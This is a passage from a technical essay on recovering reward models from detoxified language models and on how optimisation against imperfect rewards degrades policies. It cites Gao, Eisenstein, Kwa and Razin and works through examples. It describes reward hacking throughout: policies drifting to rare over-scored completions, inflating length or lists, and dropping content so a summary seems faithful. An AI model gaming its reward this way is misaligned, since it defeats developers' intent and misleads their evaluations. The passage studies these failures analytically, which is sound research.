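The main text and the appendix report different accuracies, with a gap of almost ten points for the smaller model. With 500 test sentences, any accuracy must be a multiple of 0.2%, so neither 84.15% nor 88.52% can come from a single pass over that test set. They could be averages over several runs, or results from other data. The abstract's "up to 85%" fits the appendix better. If the appendix is right, the claim that both rewards outperform the ground truth holds only for the larger model's reward, because other figures in the appendix put the ground-truth classifier at about 83%.

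The two good rewards make opposite mistakes. The smaller one misses half the toxic sentences but almost never flags a harmless one, while the larger one catches nearly all the toxic sentences but flags a quarter of the harmless ones. This difference could come from the offset rather than from what the two models learned, because moving the offset also trades one kind of mistake for the other and, according to the appendix, the errors of both rewards cluster near zero.

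### What happens when the wording changes

Joselowitz and colleagues rewrote several test comments and scored them again. Some rewrites kept the meaning and tone, while others added or removed abuse.

| Change | Ground-truth reward | 70M reward | 410M reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral paraphrase of a notice about deleting a page | 5.21 → 5.28 | 14.29 → 6.62 | 18.28 → 7.75 |
| Neutral paraphrase of a proposal about administrators | 5.23 → 5.28 | 7.21 → 7.58 | 3.44 → 3.93 |
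| Insult removed from a request to stop editing a page | 1.28 → 4.13 | 1.37 → 1.39 | −8.74 → −2.27 |
| Obscenity removed from a taunt | −3.23 → 2.26 | −1.34 → 2.70 | −9.29 → −2.02 |
| Swearing added to a comment on medieval history | 5.19 → −1.92 | 15.87 → 1.77 | 16.02 → −9.58 |
| Swearing added to a comment on Croatia | 2.42 → −3.14 | 11.50 → 0.77 | 11.04 → −18.43 |

A neutral paraphrase of the deletion notice scores less than half as much as the original under the 70M reward, although the ground-truth score barely changes. Removing the insult from the editing request raises the 70M score by only 0.02 points, compared with 2.85 for the ground truth. The 70M reward does better on the other example of each kind. But it gives the tirade about medieval history 1.77, more than it gives the editing request with the insult (1.37) or without it (1.39). Training a model to raise this score would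 therefore slightly favor the tirade.

The 410M reward moves in the right direction whenever abuse is added or removed, but both cleaned-up short comments score below zero, while all the long, polite comments score above zero. There are too few examples to tell whether length or formality is responsible, though rewards often pick up such cues.

These scores also show how much classification accuracy depends on the offset. The complete set has 18 texts, nine of them abusive. With the boundary at zero, the 70M reward classifies 15 correctly and misses three abusive texts, while the 410M reward classifies 16 correctly and wrongly flags two texts as abusive, the same pattern of errors as on the test set. Moving the boundary to 2 for the 70M reward and to −5 for the 410M reward raises the number correct to 17 and 18 respectively. These boundaries were chosen after seeing the answers, and 18 hand-picked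 texts are weak evidence, but at least some of the apparent difference between the two rewards comes from the offset, which fitting never set. Ranking measures, such as pairwise accuracy, would have avoided the problem.

Paraphrasing the notice changed the 70M reward's score by 7.7 points. A better offset would not fix this, because it would shift both scores equally.

### Training again on the recovered reward

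Joselowitz and colleagues then repeated the reinforcement learning with recovered rewards in place of the toxicity classifier. In the 2024 version of the study, the 70M model trained on the recovered reward was less toxic than both the model before reward training and the model trained on the ground-truth reward. At 410M, the recovered reward also reduced toxicity, but slightly less than the ground-truth reward did. They measured toxicity on Jigsaw comments and on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings often used to provoke toxic continuations.

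| Least toxic model of each size | Toxicity ratio, Jigsaw | Mean toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Toxicity probability, RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M, trained on the recovered reward | 0.0264 | 0.0810 | 3.49% |
| 410M, trained on the ground-truth reward | 0.0584 | 0.252 | 23.49% |

The lower toxicity in the 70M result is desirable, but it is not evidence that the reward was recovered accurately. A perfect copy of the ground-truth reward, used with the same settings, should have produced about the same toxicity as the original. Toxicity scores also don't measure whether the model still writes sensible text, since a model that produced only blank lines would have a perfect score.

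During training, the 70M run on the recovered reward had lower losses and a consistently higher average reward than the original run. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest in the 2024 version that the model may be optimising a slightly different objective that correlates with the original. But the two reward models use different scales, so a higher average doesn't mean a better result. The 2025 version normalises the averages, which removes the difference in scale, but each language model is still scored by the reward it was trained on.

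The scale of the rewards may have affected the outcome. On the 18 rewritten and original texts, the ground-truth scores span about 9 points, the 70M scores about 19 and the 410M scores about 59. Unless the training code rescales the rewards, the same β puts roughly twice as much optimisation pressure on the 70M reward as on the ground truth, and six times as much on the 410M reward. Differences in scale can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained on the 410M reward ended up more toxic than the one trained on the ground truth.

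Training the 70M model on a poor recovered reward could leave it more toxic than before. On the 18 texts, the poor 70M reward ranges from about 423 to 429, and the variation appears unrelated to toxicity. Reinforcement learning is unaffected by the 423 points that all the texts share. It responds only to the 6-point range across them, which is two-thirds as wide as the range of the ground-truth reward.

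Joselowitz and colleagues describe the poor 70M reward as a fundamental failure to capture toxic content, and trace it to reward training that had barely changed the expert. For an audit, though, a reward that doesn't separate toxic from harmless text may be close to correct. If training didn't make toxic text less likely, the inversion formula gives no reward for avoiding it. An auditor who recovers such a reward has learned that the detoxification failed, even though training a model on that reward makes the model worse.

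### The model's objective or the labels?

The descriptions of the method and the data differ on where the pairs came from. In the method description, the preferred text comes from the expert policy and the rejected text from the baseline policy, in response to the same prompt. In the data section, the sentences are labelled Jigsaw comments, used on the assumption that text is toxic before reward training and non-toxic after it. If the fit used only those comments, it contained no information about the expert, and the reward described as recovered would be an ordinary toxicity classifier.

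The poor experts are evidence against that reading. They led to much worse rewards than the good experts did, which could not happen if the experts had no effect on the fit. Joselowitz and colleagues attribute the worse rewards to the small difference between these models before and after training. So the experts must have affected the fit, either through their outputs or through their internal representations, but it is hard to say how much.

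A linear layer can classify Jigsaw comments with high accuracy without any detoxified model, so high accuracy alone doesn't show what was recovered from one. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes a linear classifier on the last layer of GPT-2, an older model with no detoxification training, that identified toxic Jigsaw comments with 94% accuracy. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) reports over 91% for the same kind of classifier in four models. These classifiers learned from a collection of more than 560,000 comments, and if most of those were harmless, some of the accuracy came from the imbalance. Still, a frozen language model clearly represents toxicity well enough for a single linear layer to detect it.

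A better test is whether the recovered reward repeats the mistakes of the ground-truth reward, a toxicity classifier, because the expert learned from that classifier rather than from the human labels on the comments. The good 410M reward agrees with the classifier on only 72.0% of the test sentences, and on another 14.6% it is right where the classifier is wrong. The poor 70M reward, which classifies every sentence as harmless, agrees with the classifier on 64.2%.

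Together, these figures imply that the classifier misses about 31% of the toxic sentences, while the 410M reward misses about 5%. The reward agrees with the human labels (84.6%) more often than with the classifier used to train its expert. Joselowitz and colleagues take the 14.6% as a sign that the reward is better at detecting some forms of toxicity. That is fair if the reward is judged as a toxicity detector, but the same figure counts against the method as a way to recover the training reward. The offset complicates this comparison too, because a boundary below zero would flag fewer sentences and might bring the reward closer to the classifier. But the 2024 version also has evidence against the method, and it doesn't depend on a boundary. While the 70M reward's accuracy rose over 30 epochs, its correlation with the ground-truth rewards stayed low and unstable.

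A follow-up study by Patel and colleagues, from the same group, removes much of the doubt about the data. For each model family, they generated 20,000 pairs, each with one completion from the base model and one from its detoxified version for the same prompt. They also used the training data to set the classification threshold instead of assuming it was zero. With standard max-margin fitting on Pythia-410M, a randomly chosen preferred text scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one about 89% of the time, a measure that doesn't depend on the reward's offset or scale.

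Retraining on a recovered reward also reduced toxicity. When Patel and colleagues trained SmolLM2-360M, another small open model, on a reward from standard recovery, about 9% of its outputs were toxic, compared with 4% when they used the ground-truth reward. So model outputs alone can yield a reward that reduces toxicity, but all these experiments involved one well-defined objective that the researchers knew in advance.

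### Choosing among sixty rewards

Joselowitz and colleagues compared the reward models from each of 60 epochs of fitting. Eight had an F1 score above 0.80 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is the best score), but their rewards differed in magnitude. They present this as non-identifiability in practice.

The example shows the mildest form of the problem, since adjusting β compensates for differences in magnitude. With a loss like the printed one, magnitudes would keep changing even after the ranking had settled. Each epoch also continues training the previous epoch's reward model, so these models are likely to be more alike than rewards from separate fits. Two rewards that did equally well on the test pairs but disagreed about other texts would be evidence of harmful ambiguity, but F1 scores and magnitudes cannot show such disagreement.

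More worryingly, accuracy in the 2024 version ranged from below 30% to above 80% for the 70M model, and from about 30% to 70% for the 410M model, over repeated runs with identical settings. A wrong offset cannot explain accuracy as low as 30%, because on a balanced test set a reward that ranks toxic text below harmless text gets at least half the sentences right wherever the boundary lies. The worst rewards must therefore have ranked many toxic sentences above harmless ones. This isn't strictly non-identifiability, since these rewards don't explain the evidence equally well. It looks more like unstable fitting, which would mislead an auditor just as much.

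Joselowitz and colleagues consider non-identifiability a strength because practitioners can choose among the rewards that fit. They have a point when a developer only wants a less toxic model. The developer doesn't need the exact reward that trained the expert and, if several rewards lead to equally good models, can pick the one that is easiest to inspect. But an auditor who wants to know what a particular model learned can't choose among the rewards this way.

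Even the developer can't use the pairs alone to choose among the candidate rewards, because all of them fit the pairs. In these experiments, the researchers chose by F1 score, which depends on human labels of toxicity. Those labels exist because the researchers knew what the model had been trained for. In 2024 they acknowledged that they found their best rewards only after many attempts and saw no consistent pattern in which ones were best. Later work from the group is less optimistic. Bou and colleagues criticize single reward estimates as overconfident, and Patel and colleagues list non-identifiability among the limitations of the 2024 method.

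Patel and colleagues try to narrow the choice of reward by giving extra weight to "failures", their term for misjudged and nearly tied pairs. They find these pairs by comparing the reward with ground-truth toxicity labels or, without labels, by looking for small or negative gaps between a pair's two scores. They then measure the distance between the recovered and ground-truth scores after removing differences in offset and scale. The distance ranges from 0, a perfect match, to 2.

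| Method | F1 (higher is better) | Distance to ground truth (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Max-margin, standard | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Max-entropy, standard | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Max-margin, failures found with labels | 0.749 | 0.669 |
| Max-entropy, failures found with labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Max-margin, failures found without labels | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Max-entropy, failures found without labels | 0.802 | 0.822 |

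The reward with the best F1 score is the second furthest from the ground truth, and the closest reward has only the fourth-best F1. If the scores were normally distributed, distances of 0.628 and 0.822 would correspond to correlations of about 0.80 and 0.66. Someone who chose by F1 would pick the less faithful reward. (Patel and colleagues write that the label-free variant comes closest to the ground truth, but their table has it the other way round.)

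The paper also proves that demanding a larger margin on the failures shrinks the set of candidate rewards. The theorem is correct, but every ranking that was possible before is still possible. Suppose a reward separates every pair by at least 1 point, and the new rule demands 2 points on the failures. Doubling all the scores satisfies the rule without changing the order of any two texts, so the rule only excludes versions of the reward whose scores are too small. In practice, giving the failures extra weight can still change the result, because no reward fits every pair and the weights affect which errors remain. But in the table, only the variants that used toxicity labels came closer to the ground truth than standard recovery did.

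## How optimisation turns ambiguity into bad behaviour

Two rewards that fit the same pairs equally well are often interchangeable for mild uses. But the difference between them shows when a developer trains a model on one of them, and it can appear suddenly.

### A completion nobody sampled

Suppose that two candidate rewards, one correct and one faulty, give 0 to the same half of a baseline model's completions and 1 to the other half. They disagree about only one further completion, which the baseline writes once in a million attempts. The correct reward gives it 0 and the faulty reward gives it 5.

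As in the earlier example with a completion this rare, 1,000 samples from an expert trained at β = 1 will probably not be enough to tell which reward is correct. Even if the expert had been trained on the faulty reward, the completion would make up at most about 0.015% of its output (e⁵, or about 148, times one in a million).

Now suppose a developer picks the faulty reward and retrains the baseline on it. The table gives the optimal policy at several penalty weights.

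| β | Share of the rare completion | Average score, faulty reward | Average score, correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.0001% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.008% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 0.33 | 24% | 1.91 | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | 95% | 4.78 | 0.05 |

At β = 0.25, the rare completion has a weight of e²⁰ (about 485 million) times one in a million, which is 485. The completions that score 1 have a combined weight of half of e⁴, about 27, and those that score 0 have 0.5. The rare completion therefore has 485 of the total weight of 513, or about 95%. If all the common completions had scored 1, its share would still have been about 90%.

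Optimisation moves probability towards texts with high scores. As it gets stronger, it reaches texts too rare to appear in the evidence, and the candidate rewards can differ on these. Some of these texts score far too high, and the policy concentrates on them because no ordinary text scores as high. As β was lowered to 0.5, the developer would have seen only improvement and would have had good reason to continue.

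The faulty reward is almost perfect on the baseline's own texts, with a mean squared error of 0.000025 and at most two misjudged pairs in a million. A low average error on the training texts can't rule out a bad optimum, because training can multiply the probability of the few texts with large errors. Roughly, a text with baseline probability $p$ gets most of the probability after training when its score leads the others by more than β log(1/$p$). For a one-in-a-million text, the required lead is 13.8 points at β = 1 but only 1.4 at β = 0.1.

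The example is simplified in two ways. Almost every long text has a probability below one in a million, so the "completion" is better understood as a class of texts, such as all answers that use a certain trick. The table also gives the policy that maximises the objective, and a short training run may not reach that policy if it never samples the trick.

There is an exact condition for the point where improvement stops. Write $R$ for the score that training maximises and $V$ for the true reward. Along the path of optimal policies,

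$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[V] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}(V,R)$$

This holds because a small increase in 1/β changes the log-probability of each text in proportion to its score minus the current average score. True reward therefore rises as long as it covaries positively with the score *among the texts the current policy generates*. In the example, the covariance turns negative when the average score passes 1, at β ≈ 0.43. From then on, even the best ordinary completion scores below average, so training makes it less likely. Accuracy on the original pairs measures the relationship between $V$ and $R$ at the start of optimisation, so it can't show where that relationship reverses.

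### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of annotators. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and used 90,000 to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

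They measured distance from the initial policy as $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ and found that two formulas fitted the gold score, one for best-of-n selection and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods. In both, $a$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first and $b$ how strongly it bends down. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, which means four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and loses all its gain at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. (Gao and colleagues warn that the second formula probably fails close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.)

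Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, a KL divergence of about 6 nats (natural-log units). The formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats.

Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so they withstood more optimisation. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance without raising the gold score, so it acted much like early stopping, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

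Random error alone can't explain the fall. If the score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of any gain in score is real and half is luck, but more selection never makes the true reward worse. The covariance formula gives the same result, because independent noise leaves the covariance between $V$ and $R$ equal to the variance of $V$, which can't be negative. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the reward model extending patterns from its training data to cases where they no longer hold. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training comparisons, and the reward model keeps favouring longer answers at lengths where they are no longer better.

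Direct alignment algorithms, which train the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, are also prone to over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the starting model but did not remove over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

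Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they had no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The developer has $M$ comparisons, a fraction $p$ of all responses suits any given prompt, and the policy may move at most $K$ nats from the baseline. The gain in true reward is then at most

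$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The second limit is the number of responses in the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so no policy can expect to do better than the best of those $2pM$. The expected maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. With $pM$ = 1,000, the ceiling is 3.9 standard deviations. Collecting 100 times as much data raises it to 4.9 and adds only 4.6 nats to the useful KL budget.

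To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score reached at any amount of selection. With noiseless labels, the predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks, while growth proportional to $\sqrt{M}$ explained 72% to 80%. A plain logarithm of $M$ fitted nearly as well as the predicted form, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The results are therefore strong evidence that the peak grows very slowly with $M$, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The researchers tested best-of-n and a reweighting of stored samples, but did not train a policy.

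In the theoretical model, excessive optimisation wastes effort but does no harm. The proxy in the proof scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons, so a response we know nothing about gets an average score. Real reward models can give such responses very high scores, which is why Gao's curves bend downward.

### Twenty-five rewards that agreed on the test set

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran what amounts to a direct test of how often rewards that fit equally well disagree where it matters, though their rewards were fitted to labelled data and not recovered from a model. They pretrained five copies of T5, an open language model, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model with different seeds, which gave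 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three model sizes.

The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that stay faithful to the article. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, average accuracies on the three tasks were 71.4%, 69.2% and 91.3%, with standard deviations of 0.8 points or less.

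The reward models agreed much less when they were used to pick the best of many summaries. When two of the largest Reddit models each picked from 16 summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 40% if they didn't. With 64 summaries, agreement fell to 43% and 26%. These rates are still far above chance, but changing only the pretraining seed would usually have led to a different summary.

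Each model also scored its own choices too highly. Picking the best of 64 Reddit summaries instead of a random one gained 2.21 points on the scores of the model that picked it, but only 1.68 points, or 76% as much, on the scores of models with a different pretraining seed. The ratio was also about 76% for every smaller number of candidates, as expected from independent noise. At this strength of selection (about 3 nats), the improvement was probably real but smaller than the selecting model's scores indicated.

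The effect was stronger with reinforcement learning. As training proceeded, the reward models agreed less and less on how to rank the policy's outputs, especially when the KL penalty was weak and when the reward models came from different pretraining seeds. Each policy had become tuned to the reward model it was trained against.

Eisenstein and colleagues then combined five reward models into an ensemble. The table gives results for the assistant task with the smallest reward models, using the average of the five scores as the ensemble's reward. A much larger reward model scored the trained policies.

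| KL penalty weight | Single reward model | Ensemble, same pretraining | Ensemble, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the choice of reward made little difference. With the weakest penalty, the single reward model produced its worst policy, while the ensemble of differently pretrained models still did fairly well, though it too had passed its peak. With the largest reward models, the single model's results had started to fall at a penalty of 0.01, while the ensemble's were still rising.

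In best-of-64 selection on Reddit summaries, outputs chosen by an ensemble of reward models with different pretraining beat the unoptimised model's outputs 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models. How the scores were combined made little difference, although taking the lowest score was generally worse.

Eisenstein and colleagues had to deal with the unknown constant for each prompt before they could combine reward models. If each model has a different constant, the median or lowest of their scores is meaningless. They added a small term to the fitting objective that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Anyone combining several recovered rewards has the same problem.

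#### Errors that every member shares

Ensembles can only help where their members disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues found several changes in the trained policies that every member rewarded:

- In the assistant task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data contained lists, and the share was the same for preferred and rejected answers. After training on the ensemble, the share was roughly 50%.
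- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage they had in common with the post also doubled. In the preference data, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.
- News summaries trained for faithfulness became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that claims little has little to get wrong.

The models had the same architecture and learned from the same pairs, so they generalised from the same weak patterns in the same way. Their agreement is therefore poor evidence that a score is right, particularly for texts far from the training data. Coste and colleagues (2023) had been more optimistic about ensembles, but they used synthetic labels.

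The choice of judge also affected how much reward hacking was visible. The large reward model that scored the policies was trained on the same preference data as the other reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when they instead used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those data. The figures in the table are therefore probably somewhat too favourable.

### When a KL penalty protects

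A KL penalty is the standard defence against this, and it worked in the rare-completion example at β = 0.5. But *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty's protection depends on how the errors are distributed. The paper writes the score as the true reward plus an error, $R = V + X$, and considers how likely extreme errors are under the baseline policy.

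A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For such scores, Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy has an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the baseline. Suppose the baseline produces scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion texts. A policy that produces them 1% of the time gains at least 10 points on average but diverges from the baseline by only 0.15 nats. A policy that produces scores above a million 0.001% of the time also gains at least 10 points and diverges by only 0.0003 nats. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy earns hardly more of it than the baseline does, because the policy behaves normally almost all the time and its rare extreme scores are errors.

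This trick fails when the tail is light. If scores above $t$ had probability $e^{-t}$, the same 10 points would take about 10 nats at either threshold. Kwa and colleagues also prove that, for light tails, lowering β raises the true reward without limit if the error is independent of the true reward and the true reward has no upper limit.

Researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, based on language models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 texts from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found none that would raise the average score much with a small change to the model. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original model and raised the average score by about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't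 exclude rare exceptions, but the results suggest that heavy tails are not the usual cause of over-optimisation.

Something else must then explain Gao's curves, and Kwa and colleagues conclude that the error and the true reward are probably not independent. Texts with large errors tend to be bad. For example, the rare completion has a true reward of 0, but the faulty reward overrates it by 5 points. No score in that example exceeds 5, so the tail is as light as possible, yet strong optimisation still ruins the policy. Capping a recovered reward would therefore prevent the heavy-tailed failure but would not make the reward safe to optimise.

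### Accurate rewards that train badly

Besides giving bad text a high score, a reward can fail by giving nearly the same score to everything the policy writes, which makes it useless for training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that low reward variance makes training slow, however accurate the reward is. Reward variance is the variance of the scores across the current policy's responses to a prompt. The time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least as fast as this variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the lower bound on that time tenfold.

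Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward can rank every pair correctly and still give all the likely responses nearly the same score. A less accurate reward that clearly separates a few good responses from the rest can then produce faster progress.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with five proxy reward models, the ground-truth reward, and a flattened copy of the ground truth that kept every ranking but reduced the gaps between scores. They first put all the rewards on a common scale, so multiplying the flattened copy's scores would not have fixed it.

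| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own texts | Accuracy on other models' texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy fitted to the policy's own texts | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy fitted to other models' texts | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Flattened ground truth | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The flattened reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. During the first couple of epochs, one proxy even raised the true reward faster than training on the ground truth did. This advantage did not last, because with longer training the true reward levels off sooner under a proxy and may fall. Across the rewards, the increase in true reward after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own texts. These figures come from a handful of rewards, one of which the researchers had built to be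 accurate and slow, so the negative correlation may not hold in general.

Razin and colleagues also found that rewards with high accuracy on other models' texts but low accuracy on the policy's own were ineffective for training and tended to cause reward hacking. The usual test of a recovered reward can miss this problem. Each held-out pair contains one expert text and one baseline text, so a reward can rank every pair correctly while giving all the baseline texts the same score. Retraining starts from the baseline, so the model would have almost nothing to learn from at first. The classifiers of Wiliński and colleagues had a similar weakness, as they were barely useful for choosing among 16 outputs of one model.

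The size of the gaps between rewards doesn't matter for best-of-n selection, where a perfectly accurate reward is always best. A recovered reward with small gaps may therefore work well for selection but badly for reinforcement learning.

### Reusing the reward on another model

Suppose recovery worked perfectly, so that the inversion formula holds exactly, and that a developer applies the reward to a new model B with the same β. The optimal policy is then

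$$\pi'_B(y) \propto \pi_B(y)\,\frac{\pi_E(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Model B's probabilities change by the same factors as the old baseline's did. For texts that the old models wrote often, these factors reflect what the expert learned from reward training. For texts they almost never wrote, the factors may be accidents of training, and a recovered reward will have had no data to fit. If B regularly writes such texts, these accidents and the recovered reward's errors matter.

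In the rare-completion example, the faulty reward looked excellent at β = 0.5, with an average true reward of 0.88. Suppose model B is identical to the original baseline except that it writes the rare completion once in a thousand attempts instead of once in a million. With the same reward and the same β, that completion makes up 84% of the output, and the true reward falls to 0.14, well below its starting value of 0.5. A successful test on the original baseline would not have revealed this problem.

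Razin and colleagues prove that, for some pairs of rewards, the first trains one family of initial policies quickly and another arbitrarily slowly, while the second does the reverse. In experiments with Pythia and Llama models and four public reward models, the best reward model depended on the language model. The reward model with the lowest score on a standard benchmark had the highest reward variance for every language model. It produced the largest increase in the reward it assigned, but not in the true reward. A ranking of reward models that ignores the language model being trained can therefore place a reward model too high or too low.

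*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) treats the reuse of a recovered reward as a separate statistical problem. An expert acts in a source environment, and the learner wants a good policy for a target environment that may differ in its dynamics, reference policy and strength of regularisation. Hao and colleagues show that the obvious method, recovering the reward and then treating it as known, passes errors from the first stage directly into the second. They propose solving both stages as one system of equations, which cancels the leading part of this effect. They tested this on a simulator of sepsis treatment.

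It is unclear how much language models would gain from the joint method. The errors it cancels come partly from having to learn how the environment responds, which a language model doesn't have to learn within a single response, because the next state is the text so far plus a token. The theory's coverage conditions are more relevant. Hao and colleagues' error bound for the joint method requires the source data to include, reasonably often, the situations that the best target policy will reach. For a language model, this means that the expert and baseline texts must cover what the *retrained* model B will write. A developer can check part of this in advance by calculating the probability the old baseline assigns to B's outputs. The developer needs to repeat the check on B's outputs after retraining, because retraining will have changed the policy.

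### What more data can cure

A developer can end up with the wrong reward because too few samples cause estimation error, or because different rewards fit the same evidence equally well (non-identifiability). Collecting more samples of the same kind fixes only the estimation error.

The rare completion is an example of estimation error. With 100,000 samples from the expert instead of 1,000, the faulty reward predicts about eight copies of it and the correct reward predicts practically none, so an auditor could tell the two rewards apart. The earlier example of the insult and the word "you" is one of non-identifiability, and a billion more texts containing both or neither would not resolve it. Both problems cause harm when optimisation moves the policy to texts on which the remaining candidate rewards disagree, so a fall in true reward doesn't show which problem caused it.

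In practice, the line between them is less sharp. A baseline policy gives some probability to every text, so in principle enough samples would include everything a retrained policy might write. But finding the kind of text that a policy $K$ nats away typically writes takes roughly $e^K$ baseline samples, which is 22,000 for 10 nats and 485 million for 20. In the law of Aouad and colleagues, the useful amount of optimisation likewise grows with the logarithm of the data. A developer who intends to optimise hard can't expect to make the policy safe by collecting more of the same pairs, even when the reward is identifiable in theory.

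In the case of the doubled Reddit summaries, for example, the preference data contained summaries of ordinary length, among which slightly longer ones did slightly better. More summaries of ordinary length would make the estimate of that tendency more precise, but would provide very little evidence about a summary twice as long.

Gathering evidence where the policy has moved is much more efficient. Gao and colleagues considered collecting new comparisons on the current policy's outputs and refitting the reward model $k$ times during optimisation. If the constants in their formula stay the same and the distances add up, refitting raises the final gold score by $b\,d\log k$. At the distance where a single round would peak, three rounds would gain roughly twice as much as one. This is an extrapolation that they did not test.

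Developers who recover a reward usually have no annotators to label the new policy's outputs. If they have the weights of the expert and the old baseline, they can instead compute the probability each model assigns to the new policy's texts and compare the log-ratio of the two with the recovered score. A large gap reveals an error in the fit before further training amplifies it. If the log-ratio and the recovered score are both high for a bad text, the problem comes from what the expert learned, and improving the recovery will not remove it.

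## How spurious features come to count as toxicity

Toxic texts usually differ from harmless ones in spelling, topic and tone as well as in their insults. A spurious feature is a property that correlates with the target in the data but that the reward should not measure. A reward model fitted to toxic and harmless texts can penalize such a feature, and the texts used for fitting may not reveal the mistake.

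### Two features, one sum

Suppose that the rejected text in every training pair contains both an insult and informal spelling ("ur an idiot"), and that the preferred text contains neither. The reward model gives a text $w_1$ points for an insult and $w_2$ points for informal spelling. The preferred text then scores 0 and the rejected text $w_1 + w_2$, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives each observed choice a probability of

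$$P = \sigma\big(-(w_1 + w_2)\big)$$

As in the earlier example of insults and the word "you", the probability depends only on the sum of the weights. Weights of (−2, 0), (−1, −1) and (0, −2) all give 88%, but they score any text that has one feature without the other differently.

| Text | (−2, 0) | (−1, −1) | (0, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a person of very limited intelligence." | −2 | −1 | 0 |
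| "thx ur the best" | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Suppose a developer uses these rewards to train a different model that writes all four combinations of tone and spelling. With β = 0.5, the optimal policies are as follows.

| Kind of text | Before training | (−2, 0) | (−1, −1) | (0, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite and formal | 40% | 56.7% | 87.4% | 78.6% |
| Friendly and informal | 30% | 42.5% | 8.9% | 1.1% |
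| Formal insults | 10% | 0.3% | 3.0% | 19.6% |
| Informal insults | 20% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% |

With weights of (−2, 0), the model learns to stop insulting people and otherwise writes much as before. It learns to spell properly when the weights are (0, −2), and formal insults become twice as common. The total share of insults still falls from 30% to 20%, so a developer who measured only toxicity would see an improvement. A reward like the second one could therefore have produced the lower toxicity that Joselowitz and colleagues and Patel and colleagues found after retraining. Stronger optimisation would not remove the formal insults, because their share levels off at 20% however low β goes.

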